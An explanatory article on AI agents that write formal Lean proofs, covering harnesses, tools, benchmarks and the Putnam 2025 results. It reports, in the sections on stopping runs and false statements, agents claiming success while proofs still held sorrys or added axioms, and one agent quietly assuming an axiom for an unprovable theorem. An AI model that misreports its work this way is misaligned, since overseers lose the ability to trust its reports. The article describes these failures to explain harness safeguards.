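# Agentic proof engineering: AI agents that write formal proofs, and how much autonomy the work requires

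## Proof assistants, and the change from single attempts to agents

A proof assistant is a computer program that lets people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs as code and checks the proofs mechanically. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to verify long arguments, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. In agentic proof engineering, AI agents write the code. An agent is a language model that works inside a project of many files, runs the proof assistant, reads the error messages and decides what to try next, sometimes for days. Until about 2025, most AI systems for formal mathematics took one statement and generated attempted proofs, usually many, until one passed. Agents now do much of the leading work, but it is less clear how much of that work requires long, independent runs.

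### What the proof assistant checks

Most recent AI provers write Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013 and first released in June 2014, according to its official manual, the Lean Language Reference. A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. Here is a small one, adapted from a summer-school lecture, Stoskopf's *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (2026):

```lean
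theorem prod_le_one (x y : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 2) :
    x * y ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

Everything before `:=` states that, for real numbers x and y, if x² + y² = 2, then xy ≤ 1. The last line is the proof, which uses a single tactic, a command that builds part of a proof automatically. `nlinarith` is a tactic for inequalities, and the hint in brackets supplies the fact that (x − y)² is never negative. On paper, one would make the same argument by expanding the square to get 2xy ≤ x² + y² = 2 and then halving both sides.

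The hint `sq_nonneg` comes from Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics for Lean. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted about 2.36 million lines in it and 254,000 declarations, which are theorems, definitions and similar named items. Writing a proof mostly consists of finding the right facts in Mathlib and fitting them together.

Tactics are complicated programs, and they have bugs. Lean guards against these bugs with a kernel, a small program that only checks finished proofs. Each tactic has to produce a proof term, a complete derivation in Lean's core logic, and the kernel checks that term against existing definitions and theorems. A bug in a tactic therefore cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. The kernel also makes unreliable language models useful as provers, because it rejects incorrect proofs even if a model is wrong 99 times in 100.

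Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. If you replace the last line of the example with `sorry`, Lean compiles the file with a warning, but the theorem remains unproved. People who work on large projects constantly write the statements first, leave a `sorry` under each, and fill them in later. As the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom, and a theorem can show the editor's "proved" check marks while it depends on an unfilled `sorry` elsewhere in the project. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, which shows whether it depends on a `sorry`.

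Even when a proof is complete, the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement captures what its writer meant, a problem researchers call statement fidelity. If someone typed ℕ (the natural numbers) in place of ℝ in the example, the theorem would still be true and provable, but the only case left would be x = y = 1, and the result would be worthless. The manual separates the question of whether the statement is right from whether the proof is valid, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool named comparator. A person writes the trusted statement in a separate file, and comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The kernel itself can also have bugs. Stoskopf lists soundness bugs in Lean's kernel from July 2026 that allowed a proof of "False",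 and seven routes to inconsistency that AI-assisted testing found in Rocq that March.

### Three different jobs

AI systems do at least three jobs with these tools, and headlines often blur them.

The simplest task is to prove a statement that someone else has already written in Lean. An attempt succeeds if the kernel accepts the proof. Most benchmarks use this kind of task.

Formalization is harder. It starts from a known proof in a paper or textbook and produces a chain of definitions, intermediate lemmas and proofs that a proof assistant accepts. The statements themselves can be wrong. People usually plan this work with a blueprint, a readable document that lists the definitions and lemmas and records which depend on which. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a mathematician, a Lean expert and an AI agent formalized the mathematician's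 preprint on Brascamp–Lieb inequalities. They produced over 8,000 lines in less than two weeks of intermittent work. The agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems on its own, and it found and revised some intermediate statements that were false as written.

Building a library is a third job, and kernel acceptance is even weaker evidence of success there, because a library has to be useful to people who were not involved in writing it. As Asher and Pellegrino point out, someone writing a Lean proof can prove an intermediate fact inside it, where nothing else can use it, or state the fact as a named lemma that any later proof can cite. About 31% of Mathlib's text is in declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with 61% in Atlas, an AI-written library of 1.8 million lines. They caution that Mathlib has had years of refactoring and that subject matter may explain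 part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI authorship. Size is clearly no longer the obstacle, since Tau Ceti, another AI-written library, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib.

### From tactic search to coding agents

The first language-model provers worked one tactic at a time. GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever built in 2020 for the Metamath proof system, proposed several next steps for the current goal, and the checker discarded the illegal ones. The program kept the surviving goals in a queue, sorted by the model's confidence, and expanded the most promising one next. OpenAI later used a similar search in Lean and retrained its model on each new batch of proofs it found. After eight rounds the prover reached 41.2% on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalized school-competition problems, against 29.3% for the best earlier system. Google DeepMind's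 AlphaProof took the search approach furthest. In 2024, it and a separate geometry program scored at silver-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, though people had translated the problems into formal language and some problems took up to three days of computation.

Step-by-step search is slow, and researchers moved on to models that write a whole proof in one go. The usual measure is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The results climbed quickly, as these figures collected by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, show for the 244 test problems of miniF2F:

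| Date | System | Solved | Method and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2021 | Proof Artifact Co-training | 29.2% | tactic search, 8 attempts |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | tactic search, 64 attempts |
| Feb 2025 | Goedel-Prover | 64.7% | 25,600 whole proofs |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 whole proofs |
| Jul 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | repeated refinement, total budget undisclosed |

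The rows use different budgets and Lean versions, so they make a chronology and not a ranking.

Heavy sampling worked on these problems because one success is enough, but it fails on long proofs. If a model proves a theorem once in a thousand tries, and the tries are independent, then at least one of 8,192 tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999^8192, or about 99.97%. However, a whole-proof attempt fails if any step fails. In Stoskopf's example, a task of 50 steps at 95% reliability each succeeds about 7.7% of the time (0.95^50), so a few dozen samples will probably include a success. At 500 steps, the same reliability gives a chance of less than one in a hundred billion, which is too low for any practical sampling budget. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, so this model is crude, but it explains why people who wanted long proofs stopped discarding failed attempts.

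When Lean rejected a proof, the leading systems of 2025 returned the error message to the model for repair, or split the theorem into smaller lemmas to prove separately. Hilbert, from September 2025, paired a general reasoning model with a specialist Lean prover and reached 99.2% on miniF2F. Seed-Prover 1.5 followed in December and was trained directly on long sequences of calls to Lean and other tools.

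By early 2026 it had become possible to do without a specialist prover. Liu and colleagues connected Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, to Lean and a theorem search tool, with no additional training for mathematics. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard undergraduate contest. AxiomProver, a closed system from the company Axiom Math, had also solved all 12. However, Claude Code could also call on a second program, built on Google's Gemini, that worked out proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Without that program, it solved only 4 of the 12.

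This history doesn't establish that the agent loop caused the gains. The language models also improved greatly over the same years, and Jiang and colleagues point out that elaborate agent systems tend to spend more and sample more in parallel. Separating these effects requires experiments with matched models and budgets.

### Why a repository is a different task from a theorem

The generation of provers that nearly solved miniF2F did badly on real projects. *RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) tested models on 613 theorems from the blueprints of six Lean projects, including the human-led effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and allowed each model 128 attempts per theorem. The best model, a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved 10.3% of them, even when given the informal proof. The same model proved over 75% of miniF2F with a quarter of the attempts.

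One reason for the drop is the length of the proofs. The main theorems in these projects have human proofs of about 17 lines on average, while the successful machine proofs averaged 6 lines for the best model and under 3 for the others. The other reason is that a main theorem typically rests on helper lemmas written for that project alone. When Poiroux and colleagues allowed the model to use these lemmas, its success rate without informal proofs rose from 8.8% to 14.7%. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and no feedback from Lean, so 10.3% was not the best achievable result even in 2025, and the size of the drop from miniF2F is more informative than the figure itself.

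*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) came closer to daily practice by collecting unfilled `sorry`s from 78 active Lean projects, so most of the tasks had no published solution. On a sample of 1,000, the best single system, an agent built on Gemini Flash 3, filled 30.3%. Two provers trained specially for Lean filled 7.7% and 11.3% with 32 attempts each, and did relatively better on projects that contained competition problems.

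One example shows that a prover can need to understand a project's own definitions as well as Mathlib. A project on Brownian motion needed a proof that a certain property of random paths (right-continuous, with limits from the left) survives when you take the squared norm, and it used its own definition of that property. One specialist prover wrote a tidy outline and put `sorry` under every step. The agent with a library search tool kept searching and finally cited a lemma that does not exist. The version without the search tool solved the problem by unfolding the project's definition and proving the two required parts directly. The search tool helped slightly across the whole sample, so this example shouldn't count as an argument against tools.

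Working in a repository with thousands of files adds problems that don't arise when filling a single gap in a proof. No model can fit all of the files in context, so something has to select the relevant ones. Statements have to be proved in an order that respects their dependencies, and Asher and Pellegrino found that the median Mathlib theorem is at the end of a chain of 15 references within its own subject area. Whoever works on the project can also change its definitions and statements, and changing one low-level definition can break proofs in files they have never opened. The kernel can't check some of the work, such as choosing a definition general enough for later files to use.

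### Four parts of autonomy

An agent needs some independence to work in such a project, but "autonomous" is a loose word. It is more useful to ask how long the agent works without human input, who chooses its next step, what actions it may take, and how many agents work together. A system can have a lot of autonomy in one of these respects and little in the others.

Run length is the easiest to measure and probably the easiest to overinterpret. AlphaProof could run for three days on one problem, but it only searched for tactics that closed a fixed goal. Liu and colleagues' agent worked strictly sequentially for between 30 minutes and 34 hours per Putnam problem, and it could switch between reading, searching, planning and proving.

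A fixed program, the model or a person can choose the next step. In the simplest feedback system that Letson and colleagues tested, a script determined every step. It prompted the model for a proof, compiled it, returned the error, and stopped after 16 rounds. Liu and colleagues' agent picked its own tools, but in their Brascamp–Lieb project the two human experts wrote hints and edited the blueprint along the way. The experts therefore provided a good share of the direction, even though the agent wrote much of the code.

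Permissions vary just as widely. SorryDB's rules forbid solutions from importing other files or adding helper lemmas. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, gives coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex free access to the file system, the build tools and Lean itself. Permission to edit a statement needs more care. In a formalization project, it lets an agent repair a lemma that someone wrote incorrectly. But when the statement is what a person wants proved, it lets the agent prove something easier instead.

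The number of agents varies widely between projects. Liu and colleagues mostly used one agent, and handed one difficult lemma to a subagent, a fresh copy with its own context. Baudart, Lelarge, Stérin and Viennot ran 141 subagents in a 2026 experiment that proved 10 of the 12 Putnam problems in Rocq. OpenAI reported using about 10,000 concurrent agents in the research behind its September 2026 claim to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow.

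The kind of system that can write formal proofs matters beyond mathematics, because some proposals for safe AI depend on such proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. This would consist of a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a proof certificate or comparable bound showing that the system meets the specification in that model. Formal proofs of single theorems such as the Kepler conjecture already took human experts a great deal of effort, and a proof about an AI system's behaviour in the world would probably be much larger, so in practice the plan depends on AI to write it. If single-shot provers were good enough,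 developers could use a tool that takes in a statement and returns text. If the job needs agents that run for days with broad permissions, the safety guarantee would come from a process that itself needs supervision, even though the kernel can check the finished proof regardless of what wrote it.

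## How one proof agent works through a Lean project

Numina-Lean-Agent, the system that Liu and colleagues ran on the 2025 Putnam problems, is a good example to study because its code and prompts are public, although the models it calls are commercial. Most of the system is Claude Code, which can edit files and run shell commands. The developers added Lean tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other programs, and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model.

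Like any agent, the proof agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model. The model chooses the next action. It keeps nothing between calls, as Stoskopf points out, so it works only from its context, the text that the harness sends with each call. The harness runs the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. It also stores the files and logs and enforces the budget.

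### A small proof from start to finish

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Suppose a project's plan lists this fact as a lemma, and a later file needs it. The session below is an invented example, but it uses only tools that Numina-Lean-Agent has.

The agent reads the plan, opens the file where the lemma belongs, and writes the statement with a `sorry` in place of the proof:

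```lean
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

`Finset.range n` is the set of whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, so 2i + 1 takes the values 1, 3, 5, up to 2n − 1. Lean compiles the file with the usual `sorry` warning, so the statement is at least well formed, but it could still be the wrong one. For example, writing `Finset.range (n + 1)` by mistake would add one odd number too many and make the theorem false. The agent can test for this by running `#eval ∑ i ∈ Finset.range 4, (2 * i + 1)`, which computes the case n = 4 and prints 16.

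Induction is the natural method: prove the case n = 0, then show that the formula for n implies the formula for n + 1. The agent's first attempt replaces the `sorry` with this:

```lean
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [ih]; ring
```

`simp` is a general simplifier, and here it only has to reduce an empty sum to 0. In the second case, `ih` is the induction hypothesis, the formula for n. `rw [ih]` replaces the left side of that formula in the goal with the right side, and `ring` proves algebraic identities.

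Lean returns one error, at `rw [ih]`, because the tactic found nothing to replace. There is no error on the line for zero, so that case is finished. To find out what went wrong in the other case, the agent puts a `sorry` there, which makes the file compile again, and asks Lean for the goal at that point:

```
n : ℕ
ih : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2
⊢ ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), (2 * i + 1) = (n + 1) ^ 2
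```

The lines above the ⊢ list what the proof may use, and the last line is what remains to prove. The hypothesis is about the first n terms, but the goal has n + 1, so the agent needs a lemma that splits off the last term.

It searches Mathlib with Loogle, a search engine that accepts the shape of an expression, for facts about `Finset.sum (Finset.range (_ + 1)) _`. Among the results is `Finset.sum_range_succ`, which states that a sum over `range (n + 1)` equals the sum over `range n` plus the last term. The agent tries rewriting with it, and the goal becomes:

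```
⊢ ∑ x ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * x + 1) + (2 * n + 1) = (n + 1) ^ 2
```

The remaining sum is exactly the one in `ih`. Replacing it with n² leaves n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which `ring` can prove. When the agent tries the whole line, Lean's answer is "no goals", meaning that nothing is left to prove. The finished proof is:

```lean
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
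  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The file now compiles without errors or warnings. The agent checks that the theorem depends only on Lean's standard axioms, commits the file to version control, and marks the lemma as done in the plan.

A strong model would probably get this lemma right the first time, but harder problems take more rounds. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) ran a similar agent with Claude Opus 5 on the 672 Lean problems of PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems. The agent compiled a median of 7 times before it submitted an accepted proof, and 56 times in the longest case.

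### What each tool does

The file editor and the shell come with Claude Code. The shell lets the agent build the project, run scripts and use version control. A model without either tool can only send text and wait for the harness to build it. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) includes a test of such a model. Every build failure used up a full model call, and the model finished its most important change only at the end of its budget.

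The Lean language server gives human users live feedback in editors such as VS Code. Numina-Lean-Agent connects to it through an open-source package, *lean-lsp-mcp*. According to the package's PyPI documentation, an agent can request all errors and warnings in a file, the goal at any line, or the definition behind a name. It can also try several tactics at one position and see the resulting goal for each, so the agent in the example could test a rewrite before committing to it. Without the server, an agent can still compile files, but it often has to work out the remaining goal from the error text. *FLARE* (2026), which uses the same package to verify that two versions of an optimization problem are equivalent, reports that looking up definitions also reduces invented facts.

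The server's messages can go out of date when files change, so the agents in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) have a separate tool that restarts the server for one file when this happens. Without such a tool, an agent could spend a long time trying to repair errors it had already fixed.

Mathlib has too many lemmas for a model to remember all their names accurately, and the names change between versions, so Numina-Lean-Agent has several search tools. One looks for names in the local project and Lean's standard library. Loogle searches by name or by shape, as in the example. LeanDex, which Liu and colleagues built, takes a description in ordinary language and searches several Lean packages at once. An agent that guesses a name instead often gets the error "unknown constant". *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026)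 reports that misidentified or misused Mathlib theorems and tactics were the largest source of errors, although search improved the results less than compiler feedback or memory did.

None of these tools supplies a mathematical idea. If the agent has chosen an approach that cannot work, Lean rejects each attempt without suggesting a different approach. Numina-Lean-Agent gets ideas from its informal prover, the Gemini program that writes proofs in ordinary prose for the agent to translate into Lean. One copy of Gemini 3 Pro, the generator, writes a proof, and another, the verifier, checks it three times. If any check finds a mistake, the generator revises the proof using the verifier's comments, for up to 20 rounds.

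On one Putnam problem, B4, Liu and colleagues compared this design with one that wrote a new proof from scratch each time. Revision produced a complete Lean proof in 5 rounds, while starting from scratch had not produced one after 10. One problem is too little to generalize from. When the agent gets stuck, it can also ask other language models for advice through a tool called the discussion partner.

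Some agents also call a model trained specially for Lean. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), GPT-5.2 can call a specialist translation model, Herald, for a first draft of a formal statement, which it then corrects using Lean's errors. Hilbert's specialist prover does more, since it proves whole subgoals. Numina-Lean-Agent has no specialist, so it mainly gives up a cheap source of short proofs and drafts. One good reason to do without a specialist is that Lean and Mathlib release new versions often, which Requena and colleagues warn can quickly make specially trained provers less useful. Another, which they also note, is that recent general models write Lean much better than earlier ones did.

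### From one lemma to a whole project

When Liu and colleagues asked Claude Code to prove a large theorem directly, it often committed to a poor formulation and got stuck. So they added a blueprint that records dependencies, which the agent uses to decide what to prove first.

For a long lemma, the agent starts with a sketch that breaks the proof into intermediate claims, with a `sorry` under each. If the sketch compiles, Lean has confirmed that the claims together imply the lemma, and each gap is now a smaller problem with its own goal. Requena and colleagues' harness makes this the normal way of working. It returns the errors if the code doesn't compile, and the open goal at each `sorry` if the code compiles with gaps. The agent can also turn a difficult gap into a separate helper lemma.

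Most repairs are as local as the one in the odd-numbers example, but some failures have little to do with the mathematics. In one case, Numina-Lean-Agent failed completely because it could not convert a number from Lean's real number type to its nonnegative real number type, a step nobody writes down on paper. The agent finished the proof only after its workflow was changed to handle such conversions in advance.

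Other failures show that the plan is wrong, so the agent may have to revise the blueprint as well as the proof. One of the false statements it repaired in the Brascamp–Lieb project was a lemma about the zero-dimensional case, which needed the extra assumption that one parameter equals zero.

Developers differ on how far an agent may change statements. Cameron Freer of MIT maintains a widely used set of instructions for coding agents that write Lean, which Freer (2026) describes as partly "a contract for how the agent should behave". The instruction file, *Lean 4 Theorem Proving* by cameronfreer, forbids the agent to change a theorem statement or add an axiom without explicit permission. A newer copy, skills.sh's *Lean 4 Theorem Proving* (2026), makes an exception for statements the agent wrote during the same formalization session. An agent that drafts its own helper lemmas needs some freedom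 to revise them, because its first versions are often slightly wrong.

The same file also sets out how the agent should check and save its work. After each edit, the agent reads Lean's messages for the edited file and then compiles the whole file. It rebuilds the full project only at checkpoints, since rebuilding is slow. A checkpoint consists of a build, an axiom check and a commit. If a later edit breaks something, the agent can go back to the last commit. Without commits, it would have to reconstruct a working version that may no longer be in its context after several hours.

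### Working within a limited context

A run of several hours produces more text than a model can read at once, and performance drops before the text reaches that limit. Liu and colleagues found that when the context became too long, the model followed instructions much less reliably and had trouble sticking to one goal. An agent therefore has to choose which text to keep in its context.

One method is to keep short notes. After each failed attempt, Requena and colleagues' agent reviews its reasoning, its code and Lean's response, then updates its notes. The next attempt starts from those notes instead of the full transcript. In their tests, this worked better and cost less than showing the model its last five attempts in full. There is less evidence that carrying notes over between sessions helps. In *Lean Skill for Claude Code*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, Freer (2025)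 described an experimental memory organized by project and file, and said he was not sure whether it helped.

The project itself is a more reliable record. Lea, presented as a backbone for formalization tools (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026), keeps the project's instructions, accumulated notes and blueprint in a workspace on disk between runs. It determines whether a lemma is complete from the latest Lean check of its proof instead of storing a separate "done" mark, so a new session can't inherit such a mark for a lemma that a later edit has broken.

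Another method is to give part of the work to a sub-agent, whose context starts empty. Numina-Lean-Agent did this with the hard step of Putnam problem A5, a lemma that alternating permutations, in which the numbers alternately rise and fall, are the most numerous kind. The agent had repeatedly got stuck on this lemma in earlier experiments, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the context had grown too long. In the successful run, a sub-agent worked only on the lemma. It asked GPT-5.2 for an informal hint, tried to formalize the hint, and could repeat these steps until Lean accepted the proof.

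Sub-agents also let a harness limit what each part of the system can do. Each of Lea's sub-agents has its own scratch folder, turn budget and list of allowed tools. One role can only read the project and look for useful lemmas, while another can edit a proof and check it. The program that directs sub-agents doesn't have to be a language model. In *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* (2026), a fixed shell program coordinated six sub-agents.

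A sub-agent that starts with an empty context may lack information about why its lemma matters. In a case study with Lea, a sub-agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the one the project needed, and the mathematician had to correct it.

Sometimes the best option is to discard the session. Stoskopf describes false assumptions that survive every iteration, and loops in which an agent keeps switching between two versions of a file. More feedback often won't help, because the mistaken belief is still in the context. A new session removes it, along with anything useful the agent did not save. The harness has to decide when to start again, and there is no general rule for this.

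### How a run stops

Letting the model decide when it is done works badly. Freer says he wrote his instructions partly because Claude Code tended to announce success without recompiling, or while its files still contained `sorry`s or newly added axioms.

A safer harness has a program make the decision. In Lwin's system, when the model ends its turn without a proof that passes the checks, the harness resumes the same session with the latest error messages and an instruction to continue. Once a proof passes, a second session with read-only access reviews it without seeing the first session's transcript. If the reviewer rejects the proof, its comments go back to the original session. On PutnamBench, the reviewer approved 662 of the 672 accepted proofs in the first round and the other 10 in the second.

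Every harness also needs limits, since some problems are beyond the agent and some statements are false. Lwin's harness stops when it reaches a limit on rounds, elapsed time or money spent, and records which kind of limit ended the run. Similarly, the final message from Claude's agent software includes the cost and shows whether the task succeeded or hit a limit, according to Anthropic's documentation. A harness for Lean still has to run its own check, because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

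Generous limits can be expensive. Lwin ran Numina-Lean-Agent's released procedure with Claude Fable 5 on 100 software-verification tasks. The procedure lets one attempt continue for up to ten rounds with no cap on compilations, and it solved 86 tasks for $2,011. Claude Code, with the same model and no special Lean tools but up to eight separate attempts per task, solved 96 for $157. The procedures differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the stopping rule.

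A proof agent needs a way to report that a statement is false. When the developers announced Numina-Lean-Agent on the Lean chat forum (Liu, 2026, *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*), Eric Wieser tried the public demo on a theorem he wanted to add to Mathlib, and the agent gave up and used an axiom. Joseph Myers confirmed that the theorem was wrong as stated, so no valid proof existed. Assuming an axiom was about the worst response available, because the resulting file compiles and hides the problem. Lea lets the agent report a false statement by treating a machine-checked counterexample as a successful result.

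### The Putnam 2025 result

Liu and colleagues, who presented the system at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, report that the informal prover raised its score from 4 to 11 out of 12 and that sub-agents added the last problem, A5. They took the formal statements from the developers of Seed-Prover 1.5 and disabled internet search so that the models could not look up solutions.

The median problem took about an hour and a half, but A5 took 34 hours, more than half of the 3,889-minute total, and its proof is 3,263 lines long. The paper gives approximate budgets of $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5. Other systems have since become faster, including *LEAP* (2026), another agent framework, which reports solving all 12 in 822 minutes. In the same paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a specialist prover, each generating up to 128 complete proofs per problem without feedback, solved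 none. These comparisons use different models and amounts of parallel work, so the times are weak evidence of which design is better.

It is less clear how much of the result the agent achieved without human help. On the forum, Myers asked whether people had set the budgets and chosen the sub-agent method, and whether they had done so after watching earlier attempts fail. He argued that making those choices after failed attempts would make the result look much more like a collaboration between people and the AI. Junqi Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets after the proofs were finished, and that the agent had decided on its own to move the subgoal into a new file.

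The paper gives a different account, in which the model got stuck on the same lemma in A5 in several earlier experiments and the researchers then adopted the sub-agent strategy. The two accounts are consistent if the researchers changed the setup and the agent then chose how to use it. If so, the agent worked alone for the 34 hours of the A5 run, but people had already used its earlier failures to decide what kind of run to try.

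## Controlled comparisons of agents and simpler provers

Numina-Lean-Agent's perfect score on the 2025 Putnam problems could have come mainly from its newer language model, Lean's error messages, splitting hard proofs into lemmas, or its large budget. Several groups have tried to separate these causes on mathematical problems by changing one thing at a time, but few gave the systems they compared the same budget.

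### Four versions of AlphaProof Nexus

In the largest comparison, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built four versions of an agent called AlphaProof Nexus. Each version starts from a Lean file that contains the target theorem with a `sorry` in place of its proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may edit, so it can add lemmas but cannot weaken the theorem.

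The plain version runs several independent provers, each of which is Gemini 3.1 Pro with one editing tool. A prover changes the file, reads Lean's errors and tries again. If the proof still has gaps when a session ends, the prover writes what it has learned in a comment, and the next session starts from that file with an empty context. Once one prover has a complete proof, the harness stops the others.

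The second version can also send open gaps to AlphaProof, the search system that DeepMind trained for olympiad problems. AlphaProof returns a proof or disproof of the statement in the gap, or a failure message.

In the third version, the provers share their unfinished proofs, or sketches, in a common pool. This needs some way to tell a promising sketch from a hopeless one, and Lean can't help, since it only checks whether a sketch compiles. So a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven sketches at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the harness turns the rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players. It then picks the sketch with the highest value of

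q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1),

where q is the sketch's rating scaled to between 0 and 1, v is the number of times provers have already started from it, and V is the total number of such starts among the 64 best sketches. After 100 starts, an untried sketch gets a bonus of 2 and one that provers have used nine times gets 0.2. The rule therefore favours good sketches but keeps giving new ones a chance.

The fourth version, the full agent, has both AlphaProof and the shared pool. It also stores every gap that AlphaProof has settled, so that no prover repeats the work.

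Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent for their main run because, when they were planning it, simpler loops had done poorly on competition problems. They gave the agent all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had stated in Lean by early February 2026, out of more than 1,200 in the online catalogue. Erdős problems are open questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The agent stopped after 3,000 sessions if it had no proof. It solved 9 problems, or 2.5%, at an inference cost of a few hundred dollars each, and two of them had been open for 56 years. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares this rate with the mathematician Terence Tao's estimate that AI succeeds on one to two percent of Erdős problems.

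The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or about 9%. This sample was easier, since Gemini had picked 500 of 2,649 open conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automatic proof. Gemini had also translated them into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's known first terms.

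After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried all four versions on the nine solved Erdős problems. The plain loop solved all nine.

To compare costs, the researchers ran the two versions with a shared pool ten times per problem, with ten provers in each run. They ran the two simpler versions 100 times with one prover and then grouped these runs into hypothetical teams. A team of ten succeeds if any member does, and its cost is the total all ten had spent by the first success. As with repeated sampling, this makes an unreliable prover look much better. If each prover succeeds 20% of the time, a team of ten succeeds about 89% of the time.

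On problems 125 and 138, the full agent cost two to five times less than the simpler versions. On the others, it was roughly half as cost-efficient. Adding AlphaProof to the plain loop made a difference beyond the margin of error on only two of the six problems in the main comparison. The shared pool was useful only with more than one prover, since a full agent with just one did worse than the plain loop.

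These results probably favor the full agent, because the nine problems are the ones it had already solved. Nobody ran the plain loop on the other 344, so we don't know whether it would have solved more or fewer than nine of the 353. The reported costs cover only the teams that succeeded, so if a system fails half the time and a failure costs as much as a success, a proof costs twice the reported figure. The costs also leave out AlphaProof's computation, but at about $60 per problem, including it would not change the ranking beyond the margin of error.

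All four versions get feedback from Lean, so the experiment measures how much DeepMind's additions helped beyond a basic loop, but not how much the loop itself helped. One hint about the loop's contribution is that AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine problems, even with about 64 hours of computation per problem on Google's TPU chips, more than twice the amount it used as a tool. But it ran in a low-compute search mode, without the extra training on each problem that had contributed to some of its olympiad results.

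### What feedback from Lean adds

Requena and colleagues tested the loop itself by building their minimal agent one part at a time. They used 100 randomly chosen problems from PutnamBench and Claude Opus 4.5, with a limit of 10,000 reasoning tokens per call. With 20 independent single-shot attempts per problem, each of the language models they tried solved only about 5%. The biggest improvement came when the model was given its previous attempt and Lean's response to it.

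*LEAP* includes a test that is easier to interpret. It uses the paper's own benchmark, Lean-IMO-Bench, which has 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, split evenly into a Basic and an Advanced set. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 of the 30 Basic problems when it wrote 128 independent proofs of each. It solved 11 with far fewer attempts when it wrote one proof of each and revised it up to 20 times using Lean's errors.

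The same data show why more sampling wouldn't have closed the gap. Gemini's proofs were correct 4.6% of the time on average, but all the successes fell on the same six problems, where about 23% of attempts worked. Lean accepted none of the more than 3,000 proofs Gemini wrote for the other 24 problems. If every problem had had the average chance of success, 128 attempts at each would almost certainly have solved them all.

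Feedback doesn't help every model, though. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained specially for Lean, solved 3 of the Basic problems with 128 samples and 2 with the revision loop, even though its training included correcting proofs from Lean's errors. LEAP's developers suggest that a general model is better at interpreting the errors and keeping track of several revisions. The numbers are too small to conclude more than that the loop gave Goedel-Prover-V2 no visible benefit.

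Lean's feedback shows whether a proof step is valid and, if not, what is wrong with it. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a prover with several cooperating parts that seems to have gained more from knowing which steps were valid than from knowing what was wrong with the others. When its developers hid the rejected attempts and error messages from the part that proposes proof steps, the system solved four fewer theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five fewer with GPT-6 Luna, about a tenth of the 37 and 53 theorems that its search phase contributed. The search could still continue from steps that Lean had confirmed. Its later rounds, which did this, found 8 theorems with Haiku and 13 with Luna that a single round missed.

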